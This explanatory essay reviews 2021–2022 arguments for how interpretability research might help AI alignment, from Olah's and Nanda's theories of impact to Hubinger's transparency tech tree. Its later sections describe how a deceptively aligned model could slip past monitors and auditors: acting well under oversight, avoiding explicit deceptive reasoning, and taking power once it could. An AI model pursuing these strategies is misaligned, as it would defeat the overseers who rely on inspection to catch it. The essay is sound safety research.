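# Why interpretability was expected to help AI alignment: the arguments of 2021 and 2022 and the replies to them

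## What is a theory of impact, and what could interpretability do in 2022?

A neural network is a program created by training rather than written line by line. Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until the outputs score well on some measure. The finished network comes with no explanation of how it works, and interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to provide one. Mechanistic interpretability, its most demanding form, tries to reverse engineer the algorithms inside a trained network from its weights and its activations, the values its neurons take on a given input. For example, it might show that certain neurons in an image classifier detect curves, and which weights make them do so. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recalls that for decades the conventional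 wisdom was that this was impossible. He names Chris Olah as one of the first to try it systematically.

Many interpretability researchers took up the work to help with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. But interpretability does not obviously help with alignment, since a researcher can find out exactly how a network detects curves without making anybody safer. Safety researchers therefore asked each other for theories of impact, which are arguments for how, step by step, a line of research would reduce a stated risk. Neel Nanda, then at Anthropic, wrote *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) because he kept hearing different arguments for how interpretability would reduce existential risk and wanted to think more clearly about his own field. He later wrote that he goes back and forth on how useful such theories are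 from day to day, compared with simply doing good science, but that he would rather keep several in mind than plan backwards from a single fragile one.

A complete theory of impact states a risk, a tool, a person who uses the tool, and what changes because they used it. For example, the risk might be inner misalignment, in which a trained model pursues a goal other than the one its developers trained it on. A game-playing model that always found the coin at the right-hand end of its training levels may have learned only to run right. In a worse case, called deceptive alignment, the model behaves well during training because it expects this to serve its own goal later. It might answer honestly while testers are watching and stop once it is in use. The tool is a method for reading the model's goals from its internals. The user is an auditor, who examines the model for misalignment before the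 company decides whether to deploy it. The outcome changes because the company withholds a misaligned model and trains another. This last part is the easiest to leave out, but even a perfect detector of deception doesn't help if the people who read its output release the model anyway.

The table lists other terms that recur in the arguments. The last four belong to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which the Alignment Research Center posed in December 2021. The problem is how to get a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer.

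| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| White-box method | A method that uses a model's internals | An auditor traces which weights make a neuron fire. |
| Black-box method | A method that uses only inputs and outputs | An auditor puts ten thousand questions to a chatbot and grades the answers. |
| Probe | A small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a given property | A probe trained on activations from true and false sentences scores a new sentence for truth. |
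| Sparse autoencoder | A network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary | The activity of 500 neurons becomes five active entries out of 4,000, one of which stands for curves. |
| Enumerative safety | The plan of listing all of a model's features and checking that none is dangerous | An auditor reads the whole list, finds nothing to do with deceiving users, and clears the model. |
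| Goodharting | The failure of a measure once a system is optimised to score well on it | Developers penalise a model whenever a lie detector fires, and it learns lies that the detector misses. |
| Predictor | The model that forecasts what sensors will show | It forecasts the picture from a camera that watches a diamond in a vault. |
| Reporter | The added part that answers questions about what the predictor knows | It answers the question whether the diamond is still there. |
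| Direct translator | A reporter that says what the predictor knows | A thief has hung a photograph before the camera, and it answers "no". |
| Human simulator | A reporter that says what a human observer would believe | It answers "yes", because a person watching the screen would. |

### What researchers had reverse engineered by March 2022

Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI began with InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. In *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), they proposed that such networks consist of features joined into circuits. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents, such as the presence of a floppy ear. The network often represents a feature as a direction in its activations, which is a particular weighted combination of neurons. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together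 carry out an identifiable computation, such as wheel and window detectors feeding into a car detector.

Their most thoroughly studied example was the curve detectors, neurons in an early layer that fire for curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron responds to a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle. Many researchers doubted that neurons really detect what they seem to detect, and the team tested the claim in several ways. They generated images that made the neurons fire as strongly as possible, and got curves. When they rotated photographs, one neuron stopped firing as the neuron for the next orientation started. For *Curve Detectors*, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how one of the neurons had responded to them. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of that neuron's expected activation, by what the team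 considered a conservative measure. The same experiments showed that the neurons were fragile, since barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve moved their activations by several standard deviations.

The team could also explain how the network computes the feature. The weights from an earlier curve detector to a later one are positive along the shape of the curve, so the algorithm can be read from the weights. In *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), they set such weights by hand to build artificial curve neurons that roughly matched the natural ones. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought this was the most exciting part of the project. His *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021) reports that deleting the natural curve neurons lowered the network's accuracy by 3.3%, and that putting in the handmade ones recovered half of the loss. He warned that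 the sample was small enough that this could be noise, and that curve detection might be one of the easiest circuits to find.

Other neurons were harder to interpret because they respond to unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues attributed such cases to superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections, so researchers cannot interpret it as they would a weight between two curve detectors. Gorton (2024) later applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1 and found that at least some of its previously uninterpretable neurons contribute to interpretable features, but researchers had no such method available in 2022.

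Language models needed a fresh start. They are transformers, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one, and blocks of ordinary neurons, the MLP layers, process it in place. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, threw out the MLP layers and studied models with at most two layers of attention. A model with none at all is just the product $W_U W_E$, where $W_E$ turns a token into a vector and $W_U$ turns a vector into scores for the next token. It can learn that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack" and nothing much deeper. With one layer, the model expands into a sum:

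$$T = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes (W_U W_{OV}^h W_E)$$

The first term is the same table of word pairs. Each attention head $h$ adds a term in which $A^h$ determines which earlier tokens the head reads from, and the bracket determines how each token it reads changes the score of every candidate for the next token. The model then converts the total scores into probabilities. The model thus amounts to a table of pairs plus tables of patterns like "keep … in mind". Reading the tables also reveals mistakes. For example, a single head that raises the scores of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the score of "keep … in bay".

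Elhage and colleagues said they understood the model the way one understands a giant linear regression or a large database. No mystery remains about its algorithm, but one expanded matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to hold in their head.

Two-layer models learned something more like a program. A head in the first layer copies information about each token into the position after it. A head in the second layer, called an induction head, uses this information to find where the current token occurred earlier, and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". It does the same for repeated strings of random tokens, so it cannot be relying on memorized phrases. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) looked for these heads in 34 transformers, including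 large ones with MLP layers. They argued that induction heads might account for most of in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a text. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational for that claim about large models.

Interpretability in 2022 was very far from being able to audit a frontier model. MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues had made little progress in understanding them. The largest circuit that anyone had reverse engineered had about 50,000 parameters, while GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion, or 3.5 million times as many. Testing a detector for deception was arguably a harder problem than size. Researchers could test a curve detector by drawing a curve and checking whether the detector fired, but they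 had no agreed definition of deception in terms of activations and no deceptively aligned model on which to try out a detector.

### Olah's case for expecting more

The earliest full case for betting that such a gap could be closed is Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), from which Nanda took several of his arguments. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches human ability in all areas.) Hubinger, an alignment researcher, presented the post as his own interpretation of Olah's views, and Olah commented that it was "pretty accurate".

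Hubinger listed four benefits in Olah's order of importance. The first was auditing. Developers could inspect a model before release and, if it had learned a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, discard it and try again. To measure progress, Olah's team played an auditing game in which one researcher tampers with a network, for example so that it labels pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles, and a second has to find the change using only interpretability tools. Hubinger made this benefit conditional on the model not actively trying to deceive the tools, a condition that later versions of the argument tend to drop. The second benefit was deliberate design, in which engineers who know why their models work improve them on purpose and foresee more of their failures. The third was feedback on process. Developers would train a model on how it reaches an answer as well as on the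 answer, though Olah and his co-authors had already warned that a model might learn to look right in the interface. The fourth was learning from a model's internals instead of letting it act, an approach Olah himself thought unlikely to be competitive.

All four require interpretability to keep working as models grow, and Olah disagreed with many of his colleagues about whether it would. He compared the work to decompiling a program. The result might be as long as the source code of the Linux operating system, but it would be faithful to the network and readable by people. He also expected models to become easier to interpret for a while as they improved. He thought that very simple models are clear, mid-level ones rely on confused concepts because they lack the capacity for better ones, and stronger ones form crisp concepts until, somewhere past human level, the concepts become alien to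 us. His evidence was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older image classifier.

The argument relies heavily on that one comparison between two vision models. Daniel Filan, in a review posted under Hubinger's account, objected that a system can use concepts people would understand without people being able to find them. Neuroscientists, for example, cannot easily recover our everyday concepts from the brain's wiring. He also did not expect inspecting every neuron by hand to scale. Christiano feared that in larger models the most interpretable parts get easier to understand while the least interpretable parts get harder, which could make progress look better than it is. But scale itself did not worry him, because he thought people could probably eventually automate whatever steps a human takes to understand a circuit. He thought the field lacked a good understanding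 of even small pieces. The work on curve detectors supports this view. When asked in 2019 what "faithful" meant, Gabriel Goh of Olah's team proposed a readable network that could replace the original "with no impact on final accuracy". The handmade curve circuit of 2021 got about halfway to that standard.

Olah made the safety case in his own words in October 2021, when Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, invited proposals for alignment research. *Interpretability* divides safety problems into known and unknown ones. Developers can test for the problems they anticipate and train them away with human feedback. They have no comparable method for problems they did not anticipate, or for a model that behaves well in training and differently outside it. Olah's extreme example was the "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a model that behaves well on purpose until people can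 no longer stop it. Hubinger's version of auditing had set this case aside, but Olah made it part of the motivation. Software engineers also face unknown problems, and they cope because they can read code as well as test it. If researchers could turn a network's parameters into readable algorithms, auditors could do the same.

He had one piece of evidence that this works in practice. Researchers who examined CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, had found neurons for religion, pregnancy, mental health and other protected attributes that studies of bias seldom look at. They could see some of these neurons affecting the model's output; one associated with Asian culture raised the probability of the phrase "I feel pressured". This is a fair example of researchers inspecting a model and finding something nobody had thought to test for. CLIP was not hiding anything, though, so the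 example supports the part of the argument about unanticipated problems but not the part about the treacherous turn.

Olah acknowledged that nobody fully understood any non-trivial network, and that in the closest case, InceptionV1, about 30% of the neurons were understood. He hoped to find structure that would reduce the work. In early vision, treating the rotated copies of a feature as one had simplified some circuits by as much as a factor of 50. He imagined a big success in which researchers found that 0.1% of a language model handles all its social reasoning, so that any attempt to mislead people would have to show up there.

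The call identifies a risk, a tool and a user, but gives much less detail about what happens after an auditor finds something. A programmer who finds a bug in ordinary code can usually correct the line, but the work on curves and induction heads suggested no equally simple way to correct a model's goal. Christiano made a more modest claim in his reply a week later, writing that the simplest case for interpretability is that it gives clearer warning of an impending problem, which "may or may not be enough for us to get our act together".

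## What did the 2022 lists contain?

Nanda spent only one to three hours on *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, which he posted on 11 March 2022, five months after Olah's call for proposals. He called the list scattered and early-stage, and said it was his own opinion rather than Anthropic's. He also said he had not thought hard about the categories and could have used far fewer.

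Nanda announced 19 arguments and then added a twentieth, about eliciting latent knowledge, which he credited to Tao Lin. When a reader asked how this argument was supposed to work, Nanda replied that he did not yet understand the problem well enough to comment. The list still met a need. The person who announced that the forum was featuring the post admitted that they had long had a vague sense that interpretability should help somehow, but had found it surprisingly hard to spell out how.

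The table groups the 20 entries by when someone would use the tool or what they had learned from it. The numbers follow Nanda's order. The last column shows how a small discussion group that he ran ranked each entry.

| When | Theory | What is meant to happen | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1. Force-multiplier on alignment research | Researchers see why a model gives misaligned answers, and so learn more from each experiment. | 1 |
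| | 2. Better prediction of future systems | Researchers find regularities in how models change with scale, and extrapolate them. | 7 |
| | 6. Empirical evidence for or against threat models | Researchers look in real models for dangers known only from theory, such as inner misalignment. | 4 |
| | 17. Forecasting discontinuities | Researchers estimate how likely a system's abilities or alignment are to change suddenly. | 11 |
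| During training | 7. Improving human feedback | People reward a model for doing the right thing for the right reasons. | 8 |
| | 8. Informed oversight | Each round of a repeated training scheme includes a check that the system is aligned. | 5 |
| | 9. Interpretability tools in the loss function | Training itself penalises whatever the tool flags. | 13 |
| | 18. Intervening on training | Developers notice misalignment before the model is able to hide it. | 6 |
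| | 19. Auditing a training run | Developers stop a bad run early and can afford more attempts. | 10 |
| | 20. Eliciting latent knowledge | Training favours a reporter whose behaviour has a short explanation. | Not ranked |
| After training | 3. Auditing | Developers check the finished model and deploy it only if they are confident it is safe. | 3 |
| | 4. Auditing for deception | Developers check the finished model for deception alone. | 2 |
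| | 15. Microscope AI | People find out from a model's internals how it does a task, and do the task themselves. | 17 |
| | 16. Training AIs to interpret other AIs | Aligned systems near human level examine more powerful ones. | 9 |
| On society | 5. Enabling coordination and cooperation | Developers interpret each other's systems and so trust each other more. | 19 |
| | 10. Norm setting | People come to expect a company to interpret a system before releasing it. | 12 |
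| | 11. Enabling regulation | Regulators write better rules because tools exist for checking models against them. | 18 |
| | 12. Cultural shift 1 | Machine learning researchers understand their models better, and so understand how they fail. | 14 |
| | 13. Cultural shift 2 | The same researchers notice how little they understand. | 16 |
| No particular stage | 14. Epistemic learned helplessness | Understanding a black box will surely help somehow. | 15 |

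The total of 20 means little, because Nanda split some arguments and merged others. Auditing appears three times: for finished models, for deception in finished models, and for training runs still in progress. He listed deception separately because he considered detecting it much easier than a full audit. An auditor might catch it by looking at random parts of a model and working out what they do, so this argument could hold even if interpretability turned out harder than he hoped. He noted that two other arguments, better human feedback and informed oversight, also overlap. Informed oversight belongs to proposals in which a person working with a model trains a stronger model, then works with that one to train the next. Better feedback would also help with the language models that companies were already training on human ratings.

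The entry on threat models contains three arguments. If researchers found a real case of inner misalignment, they would have evidence about whether the theory was right. They could also show the case to sceptics and draw more people into working on the problem. And if the case was a model that seemed aligned while deceiving its developers, it might persuade the whole field to slow down. The last two benefits, unlike the first, depend on how other people react.

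Few entries include a risk, a tool, a user and a changed outcome. Auditing comes closest. Nanda summed up its benefit as a mulligan, a golfer's free second shot, but didn't explain why the second attempt at training should go better than the first. The force-multiplier argument isn't tied to a particular risk, because its benefit would come through whatever research the better data happened to help. The entry on epistemic learned helplessness, a phrase for giving up on judging arguments one cannot evaluate, includes none of the four. Nanda wrote there, "Idk man, do we even need a theory of impact?" Scientists often defend basic research this way, but nobody could use the argument to find out that interpretability was failing to help.

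### How a discussion group ranked the theories

The group quickly rated each of the first 19 entries out of ten. The force-multiplier argument scored highest, followed by auditing for deception and auditing in general. Cooperation between developers came last, just below regulation and microscope AI. Four of the five theories about society finished in the bottom six. Learned helplessness scored higher than microscope AI, even though microscope AI describes a way of using a model safely.

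The ratings are very weak evidence about which theories are good. Nanda called them off-the-cuff hot takes and did not expect the participants to stand by them. Other people also had different preferences. One reader who filled in the ratings afterwards was much more interested in cooperation than the group, which had ranked it last. Another came back to the list some months later and most strongly endorsed better prediction of future systems, which the group had ranked seventh.

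The combined ranking also hides a sharp disagreement over when to use interpretability tools. Auditing a finished model came third, but it was the most controversial of the highly rated entries, and Nanda was much more excited about it than others in the discussion were. He doubted that a tool would keep working once training optimised a model against it, whereas a model that had never received feedback on its internal representations might not know how to disguise them. Others took the opposite view, that using the tools during training could steer the process away from deceptive models before any became sophisticated. Informed oversight and intervening on training came fifth and sixth, but including the tools in the loss function, the most direct way to use them in training, came only thirteenth.

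A score out of ten also mixes separate judgements. A participant might give microscope AI a low score because they think it would not help much, that nobody could build the tools for it, or that companies would deploy agents anyway. These reasons call for different responses. Researchers can work on the tools if those are the obstacle, but better tools won't help if companies would ignore the results.

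### Starting from the alignment problem

Nanda asked what interpretability might be good for. Dorner and Gavenčiak (2020), in a post on Robert Kirk's website, had instead asked what various alignment research agendas would each need from it. They thought the agendas would benefit from meaningfully different tools, and that knowing the differences would help researchers decide what to work on. After Nanda's post, a second collection, *Another list of theories of impact for interpretability*, came out on 13 April 2022, and two longer analyses appeared by July.

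Evan R. Murphy published the first of these lists in May. He used Hubinger's division of the alignment problem into four parts. Outer alignment concerns whether people would like a model that pursued its training objective. Inner alignment concerns whether training produces a model that pursues that objective. The other two parts concern competitiveness, namely whether a careful developer could do the training without losing its lead, and whether the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI for. Murphy judged inner alignment to be the hardest part, if he had to pick one, and then imagined seven scenarios in which interpretability research went very well.

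In the most ambitious scenario, researchers can fully understand any neural network in a reasonably short time, and can detect deceptive alignment by examining the network's details. This solves the inner alignment problem for a range of training proposals, including some that have good-looking objectives but could not otherwise be trusted to produce the intended model. Most of the scenarios help with inner alignment first, and through it with outer alignment and performance. The effect on training costs is mixed, because developers who catch a fault early can skip the rest of the training run, but running the tools also takes computing power.

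Murphy said explicitly that interpretability cannot solve alignment by itself and must be combined with a proposal for how to train or design the system, a point that Nanda's list leaves implicit. He observed that all 11 proposals in a comparison Hubinger had made in 2020 relied on tools for seeing inside models. This is a better reason for working on interpretability than the number of entries on a list, because it shows that several otherwise different plans need the same missing tools, though it does not show that anybody can build them. Among his general reasons for pessimism, Murphy mentioned a lie detector that is right 99% of the time. It would be an impressive achievement, but the remaining 1% might still be too much risk for a developer deploying a system that could try to deceive people.

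He gave up some breadth in exchange, mentioning norms and cultural change only briefly and largely setting aside governance to explore a world in which technical research leads to alignment.

### What each theory would require of the tools

*How interpretability can be impactful* (July 2022) stays much closer to Nanda's list. Its author wrote it in a training programme for alignment researchers, after discussions with Hubinger, and took most of the ideas from Nanda to elaborate on them. The new list has 17 entries instead of 20. The author treated auditing for deception as a narrower version of auditing a finished model, discussed sudden changes under better prediction, and combined the two cultural shifts into one entry. Intervening on training and auditing a training run were also merged. The author dropped learned helplessness and added two entries. The first is that interpretability will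 help in ways nobody can predict, supported by the unexpected neurons that researchers had found in CLIP. The second is understanding the training process itself. Researchers might, for example, trace how certain training data led a model to pursue a stand-in for the intended goal, and then change the data.

The more important addition was a set of questions about each theory. The author asked how valuable success would be, what other people would have to do, what harm might follow, and what the tool itself would need to achieve. A comprehensive tool can check a property across the whole model, while a partial tool can check only some of it. Tools also differ in what they cost to run, in how much they worsen the model's performance, and in how reliably they work on other models or on a model that tries to fool them. The demands come out very differently for different theories:

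| Theory | How much the tool must reveal | Cost | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing a finished model | The whole model | Can be high, since developers run the tool only at the end | Near perfect, because a deceptive model may try to hide |
| Auditing during training | The whole model | Matters more, since developers run the tool repeatedly | Lower, if the tool catches deception as it arises |
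| Evidence about threat models | For some failures, perhaps only part of the model | Cheaper tools would find more cases | Lower, since the simplest deceptive model may be bad at hiding |
| Force-multiplier on research | Anything that yields new knowledge | Low enough for alignment researchers to adopt the tool | Modest reliability would still help |
| Better prediction | Properties that persist as models grow | Can be high | The tool must work on a range of models |
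| Regulation | The whole model | Very low | The tool must work across architectures |

These are one person's judgements, made when nobody had a tool that could audit a large model, but they explain a difference between the theories that the ranking could not. The discussion group's favourite theory, the force-multiplier, requires the least from the tools, while the full audit, which the group ranked third, requires nearly the most. A researcher who doubts that anyone will ever understand a whole model can therefore accept the force-multiplier argument and reject the audit without contradiction.

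The analysis also complicates Nanda's hope that checking for deception is a much lower bar. The author agreed that it could be easier, for example if deception could arise in only one identifiable module. But a model might have the wrong goal and behave honestly only because of a mistake in its reasoning. It would pass a check for deception, then correct its mistake when it saw new data after deployment and start deceiving people. To catch this case in advance, an auditor would have to read the model's goal, which is harder than checking for deception.

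Two of the list's main uses for interpretability, training and auditing, may conflict, at least when developers use the same tool for both. If they put the tool into the loss function, a deceptive model can learn to fool it, which makes a final audit with that tool less reliable. Many of the remaining theories require tools that explain nearly all of a model, because alignment depends on the model's worst behaviour, and a partial understanding could miss it. This shared requirement weakens the case for interpretability that rests on having many theories. Twenty independent arguments would make a strong case even if each were doubtful, but many of these would fail together if nobody could build such comprehensive tools.

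The author therefore recommended finding out whether such tools were possible before worrying about how they scale. Researchers who scaled up too early might concentrate on the parts of models that are easiest to interpret and neglect the rest. This resembles Christiano's worry about progress that looks better than it is. But the author thought that, in the long run, failure to scale was the most likely reason interpretability would have no impact.

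The same heading can cover different arguments. Nanda proposed training AIs to interpret more powerful AIs so that people could understand the more powerful systems. The July analysis uses the heading for a world that already contains many advanced systems, which might interact in dangerous ways, for example by using up resources at a runaway rate. AIs would report on each other up a hierarchy, like managers reporting to a chief executive. This plan addresses a different risk and needs tools that work more or less in real time, so a researcher might have agreed with one argument but not the other.

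### Nanda's review and the 2023 exercise

In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, which began as a reply to Nanda's list and grew into a broader critique. Nanda later reviewed his list and conceded that he could have written a better and more robust post, and that some of the theories were much more important than others. He was still very satisfied with the result of a few hours' work. He wrote that his main point, that interpretability can help in a number of ways, "basically stands", and he largely agreed with the replies to Segerie from the alignment researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah.

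The claim that interpretability can help in many ways is easy to defend, because it would still be true if ten of the 20 theories failed. But it is little help to a researcher choosing between projects, and Nanda did not revise the ranking or say which theories he now considered important.

*Impact stories for model internals* (2023), prepared for a session at a workshop for AI researchers that summer, tried to make the choice easier. It took inspiration from Nanda's list but reorganised it into 11 "impact stories". Its author had found that some entries on existing lists mixed several ideas, and that others did not need interpretability at all, because a method can use a model's activations without anyone understanding what they mean. The title therefore refers to "model internals" rather than interpretability.

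Mechanistic anomaly detection, one of the stories missing from Nanda's list, shows the difference. Suppose a model usually answers questions by trying to be honest, but on one occasion picks the answer that people would most like to hear. A detector might flag that answer for inspection because an unusual process produced it, even if nobody could say what either process was. The author also added model editing, in which developers change a model's behaviour by changing its internals, and finding adversarial examples, which are inputs that make a model misbehave. The author dropped regulation, norms and cooperation between developers, and kept only a social argument about communicating risk. Researchers could show the public a well-understood model from three years earlier beside the poorly understood one that a company was about to deploy. The author noted that progress in interpretability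 could instead create a false sense of security.

The author suggested comparing the stories by how much human understanding each one needs, how completely someone must explain the model, and whether other methods could do the same job. In auditing, the completeness needed depends on the result. Finding a dangerous capability is useful even if the method was crude, but finding nothing means little unless the search was extremely thorough. "Auditing" on Nanda's list covers both the modest task of finding some problems and the very demanding one of showing that there are none.

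People at the workshop did not agree on which story mattered most. Before it began, a few people who worked on AI safety gave feedback on the draft, and each had a different favourite: scientific understanding, model editing and auditing. Attendees were most excited about auditing, making models unlearn things, anomaly detection, eliciting latent knowledge and general scientific understanding. The author had expected more scepticism about anomaly detection and latent knowledge. The attendees had all chosen to come to a session about model internals, so their preferences are weak evidence of what other researchers thought.

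## Can looking inside a trained model reveal deception?

A deceptively aligned model and a model that has the intended goal both give testers the answers they want. A further test can distinguish them only if it reproduces the conditions under which the deceptive model would act differently, and those conditions may be impossible to stage. In Christiano's example, a model could behave well until its input contains the factors of a huge number that nobody can factor. The model can easily check the factors by multiplying them, but testers cannot find them and so cannot write the input that would expose the model.

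Suspicious behaviour is also ambiguous. Hubinger argued in *Monitoring for deceptive alignment* (2022) that testers would have clear evidence of deception if a model's behaviour changed substantially with how closely people oversaw it. One reader replied that people behave differently around their boss than alone at home without trying to deceive the boss. Similarly, a robot might tidy a room only when an overseer is present because an overseer was always there when it earned its rewards. Hubinger conceded that he had put the point a bit too strongly, but he still thought such a model quite dangerous because it has a goal it pursues only when it thinks nobody is looking. To settle such cases, testers need to know why a model behaves as it does, which its internals might reveal.

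### Why Nanda expected deception to be easier to find than other faults

In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, Nanda called auditing for deception "a much lower bar" than a full audit, since inspecting random parts of a model might be enough. Whether it would be enough depends on how much of the model takes part in the deception. Suppose that a share $p$ of the model's components take part, and that the auditor examines $n$ components at random. The chance of examining at least one of the guilty components is

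$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If one component in 100 takes part in deception, an auditor who examines 300 has a 95% chance of including one. If one in 100,000 does, the chance falls to 0.3%. The auditor must also recognise that the component is involved in deception. Segerie criticised this step in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He described auditing for deception as the main motivation for interpretability research, but said he did not understand how reverse engineering a random circuit in a model such as GPT-2 would help with it. An induction head, for example, would presumably look the same in an honest model and a deceptive one.

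It is also unclear what an auditor should count as evidence that a model is deceptive. A reader of Nanda's list said that even an aligned model would probably consider deceiving its developers in some situations, if only to reject the idea. The reader thought an auditor would learn more by checking whether the model was actively planning to kill people.

Nanda was optimistic mainly because training gives a model feedback on its outputs but not on how it represents its thoughts. Interpretability tools might therefore easily catch a very sophisticated model whose deception was impossible to detect from its outputs. Nanda compared the model's position to his own if sophisticated aliens were reading his mind, since he would not know how to think deceptive thoughts that their tools would miss. This argument holds only as long as developers don't use the tools in training.

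Others in his discussion group thought a model might not need to disguise its deceptive thoughts, because it could get by with very few of them. A person who knows that someone will scan their mind could get used to acting on stored conclusions without thinking about them. In rare unobserved moments, they could work out innocent-sounding rules that lead to the harmful action later. A scan at the time of the action would find somebody following ordinary rules. Another reader thought Nanda had the analogy backwards. People examining a powerful AI's mind would resemble five-year-olds more than aliens, and most adults have a good idea of how to keep a secret from five-year-olds.

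These replies don't dispute Nanda's premise that a model doesn't know which activations a tool reads, and the premise may well be true. But a model needs that knowledge only to hide deceptive reasoning that is present, and a general habit of avoiding such reasoning would be equally effective. The argument therefore depends on how much explicit deceptive reasoning a model needs to deceive people, and nobody in 2022 had a deceptive model in which to measure this.

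### Which tools would catch a deceptive model?

Hubinger gave the most detailed answer to this question in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (June 2022), which sets out eight levels of interpretability that he expected the field to need, roughly from easiest to hardest. He warned that he would probably be wrong in various ways, and that researchers would in practice solve parts of several levels at once.

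The tree relies on a distinction between best-case and worst-case transparency. In the best case, a researcher picks a component and works out what it does. In the worst case, the researcher asks whether anything in the model has a given property. If $D(c)$ means that component $c$ helps the model to deceive people, best-case work establishes $D(c)$ or its opposite for a chosen $c$. Clearing a model requires the much stronger claim

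$$\neg \exists c \; D(c)$$

where $c$ has to range over combinations of components as well as single ones. The work on curve detectors and induction heads was best-case work, whereas alignment is mostly a worst-case property.

Hubinger also distinguished tools that need to work only on a model that isn't trying to evade them from tools that are "robust to training". A tool is robust to training if it still gives correct answers after developers have trained the model on its output. He used "deceptive model" to mean a deceptively aligned one, not just any model that can lie.

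| Level | What researchers could do | Would it catch a deceptive model? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Best-case inspection | Understand most of the important components of a trained model | Only by luck |
| 2. Best-case training process | Explain why those components developed during training | Only by luck |
| 3. Best-case, robust to training | Train a model to have a property in a chosen part, and get the real property | No |
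| 4. Worst-case inspection, non-deceptive models | Determine whether a structure exists anywhere in a model that isn't hiding it | No |
| 5. Worst-case training process, non-deceptive models | Explain how such a structure arose | No |
| 6. Worst-case, robust to training, non-deceptive models | Train a model so that a structure is absent everywhere | No, but it might prevent one from developing |
| 7. Worst-case training process, deceptive models | Detect deception as it develops, even if the model tries to evade the tools | Yes |
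| 8. Worst-case, robust to training, deceptive models | Train the deception away | Yes, and it would also remove the deception |

Only the last two levels would reliably catch a deceptive model. At the first level, auditors might happen to understand the parts that reveal the deception, but it could equally be in parts they do not understand, or in how the understood parts interact. A model that knew about interpretability tools could also adopt a simple policy of rarely thinking about deception. Hubinger thought that research in 2022 had made good progress on the first level and some on the second, such as the discovery that induction heads form during a sudden change in training, but he called progress on the third "essentially nonexistent".

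The tools at levels four and five give trustworthy results only for models that are not deceptive, so an auditor must already know that a model isn't deceptive to rely on a clean result. This circularity is a problem for the simplest kind of audit, in which someone inspects the finished model with a good tool, finds nothing and approves it.

Hubinger's level six avoided this circularity by checking for something that must come before deception, a method he called precursor checking. A model that deceives its developers for the sake of a later goal must plan fairly far ahead. If developers could keep a model's planning horizon short throughout training, and verify this while the model was still honest, they might never have to detect deception. At this level, Hubinger would start to believe that a solution to alignment was solidly within reach. The method fails if a model can become deceptive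 without the precursor. Hubinger himself gave the example of a model with a short horizon that cooperates with future versions of itself, so that the series of models acts much like one that plans far ahead.

He ranked level seven as harder than level six because at level seven the tools must withstand a deceptive model, which could be as intelligent as a person or more so. At level six they must withstand gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps. Gradient descent has more computing power than the model and more direct access to the model's internals, but it is a simple process whose individual steps researchers might learn to understand.

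His description of what such a model could do is also the best reply to Nanda's asymmetry. The model could commit itself to acting aligned until something very strange happens, and only then reconsider everything. It would not need to know how its activations encode its thoughts, because it would be changing what it thinks about. Hubinger guessed that people could learn to fool any lie detector that current neuroscience could build, perhaps just by reasoning about how the machine works. He acknowledged that the comparison with people is imperfect. Researchers have much better access to a model's neurons than to a person's, but a model may also have more control over its own thinking than a person does.

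Nanda preferred to audit the finished model, but Hubinger thought this might be too late. He suspected that researchers could understand a deceptive model only by understanding how training had produced it, since they might then see it planning how to evade them before the plan was complete. On this view, catching deception would require a worst-case understanding of an entire training run, but the largest circuit reverse-engineered at the time was millions of times smaller than a large language model.

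### A deceptive model with no deceptive thoughts

In *Monitoring for deceptive alignment*, published in September 2022, Hubinger asked DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to commit to looking for deceptive alignment in their models. Testers could make oversight appear weaker than it is and catch a model in the act, or they could find evidence of the deception inside the model before it acts. Hubinger thought the second approach would be ideal, but that it seemed to need fairly advanced tools that the field might never get.

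In a footnote he added that a deceptively aligned model need not be thinking about deception when somebody examines it. Just as a robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what it would do in a jungle, a model that has never had an opportunity to seize power need not have worked out what it would do with one. It may have concluded only that doing what an overseer wants is a good general way to gain influence. This reasoning makes it behave well in every test and contains no plan to betray anybody, but the model might still seize power when the opportunity came.

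An auditor who searches such a model for a plan will correctly report that there isn't one. To catch the model, the auditor would have to find the goal behind its good behaviour and work out what it would do in a situation it has never considered. That is much closer to the full audit Nanda hoped to avoid, so the objection removes much of the reason for calling deception the lower bar. It also differs from the discussion group's worry about a model that suppresses its deceptive thoughts, because Hubinger's model has no such thoughts to suppress.

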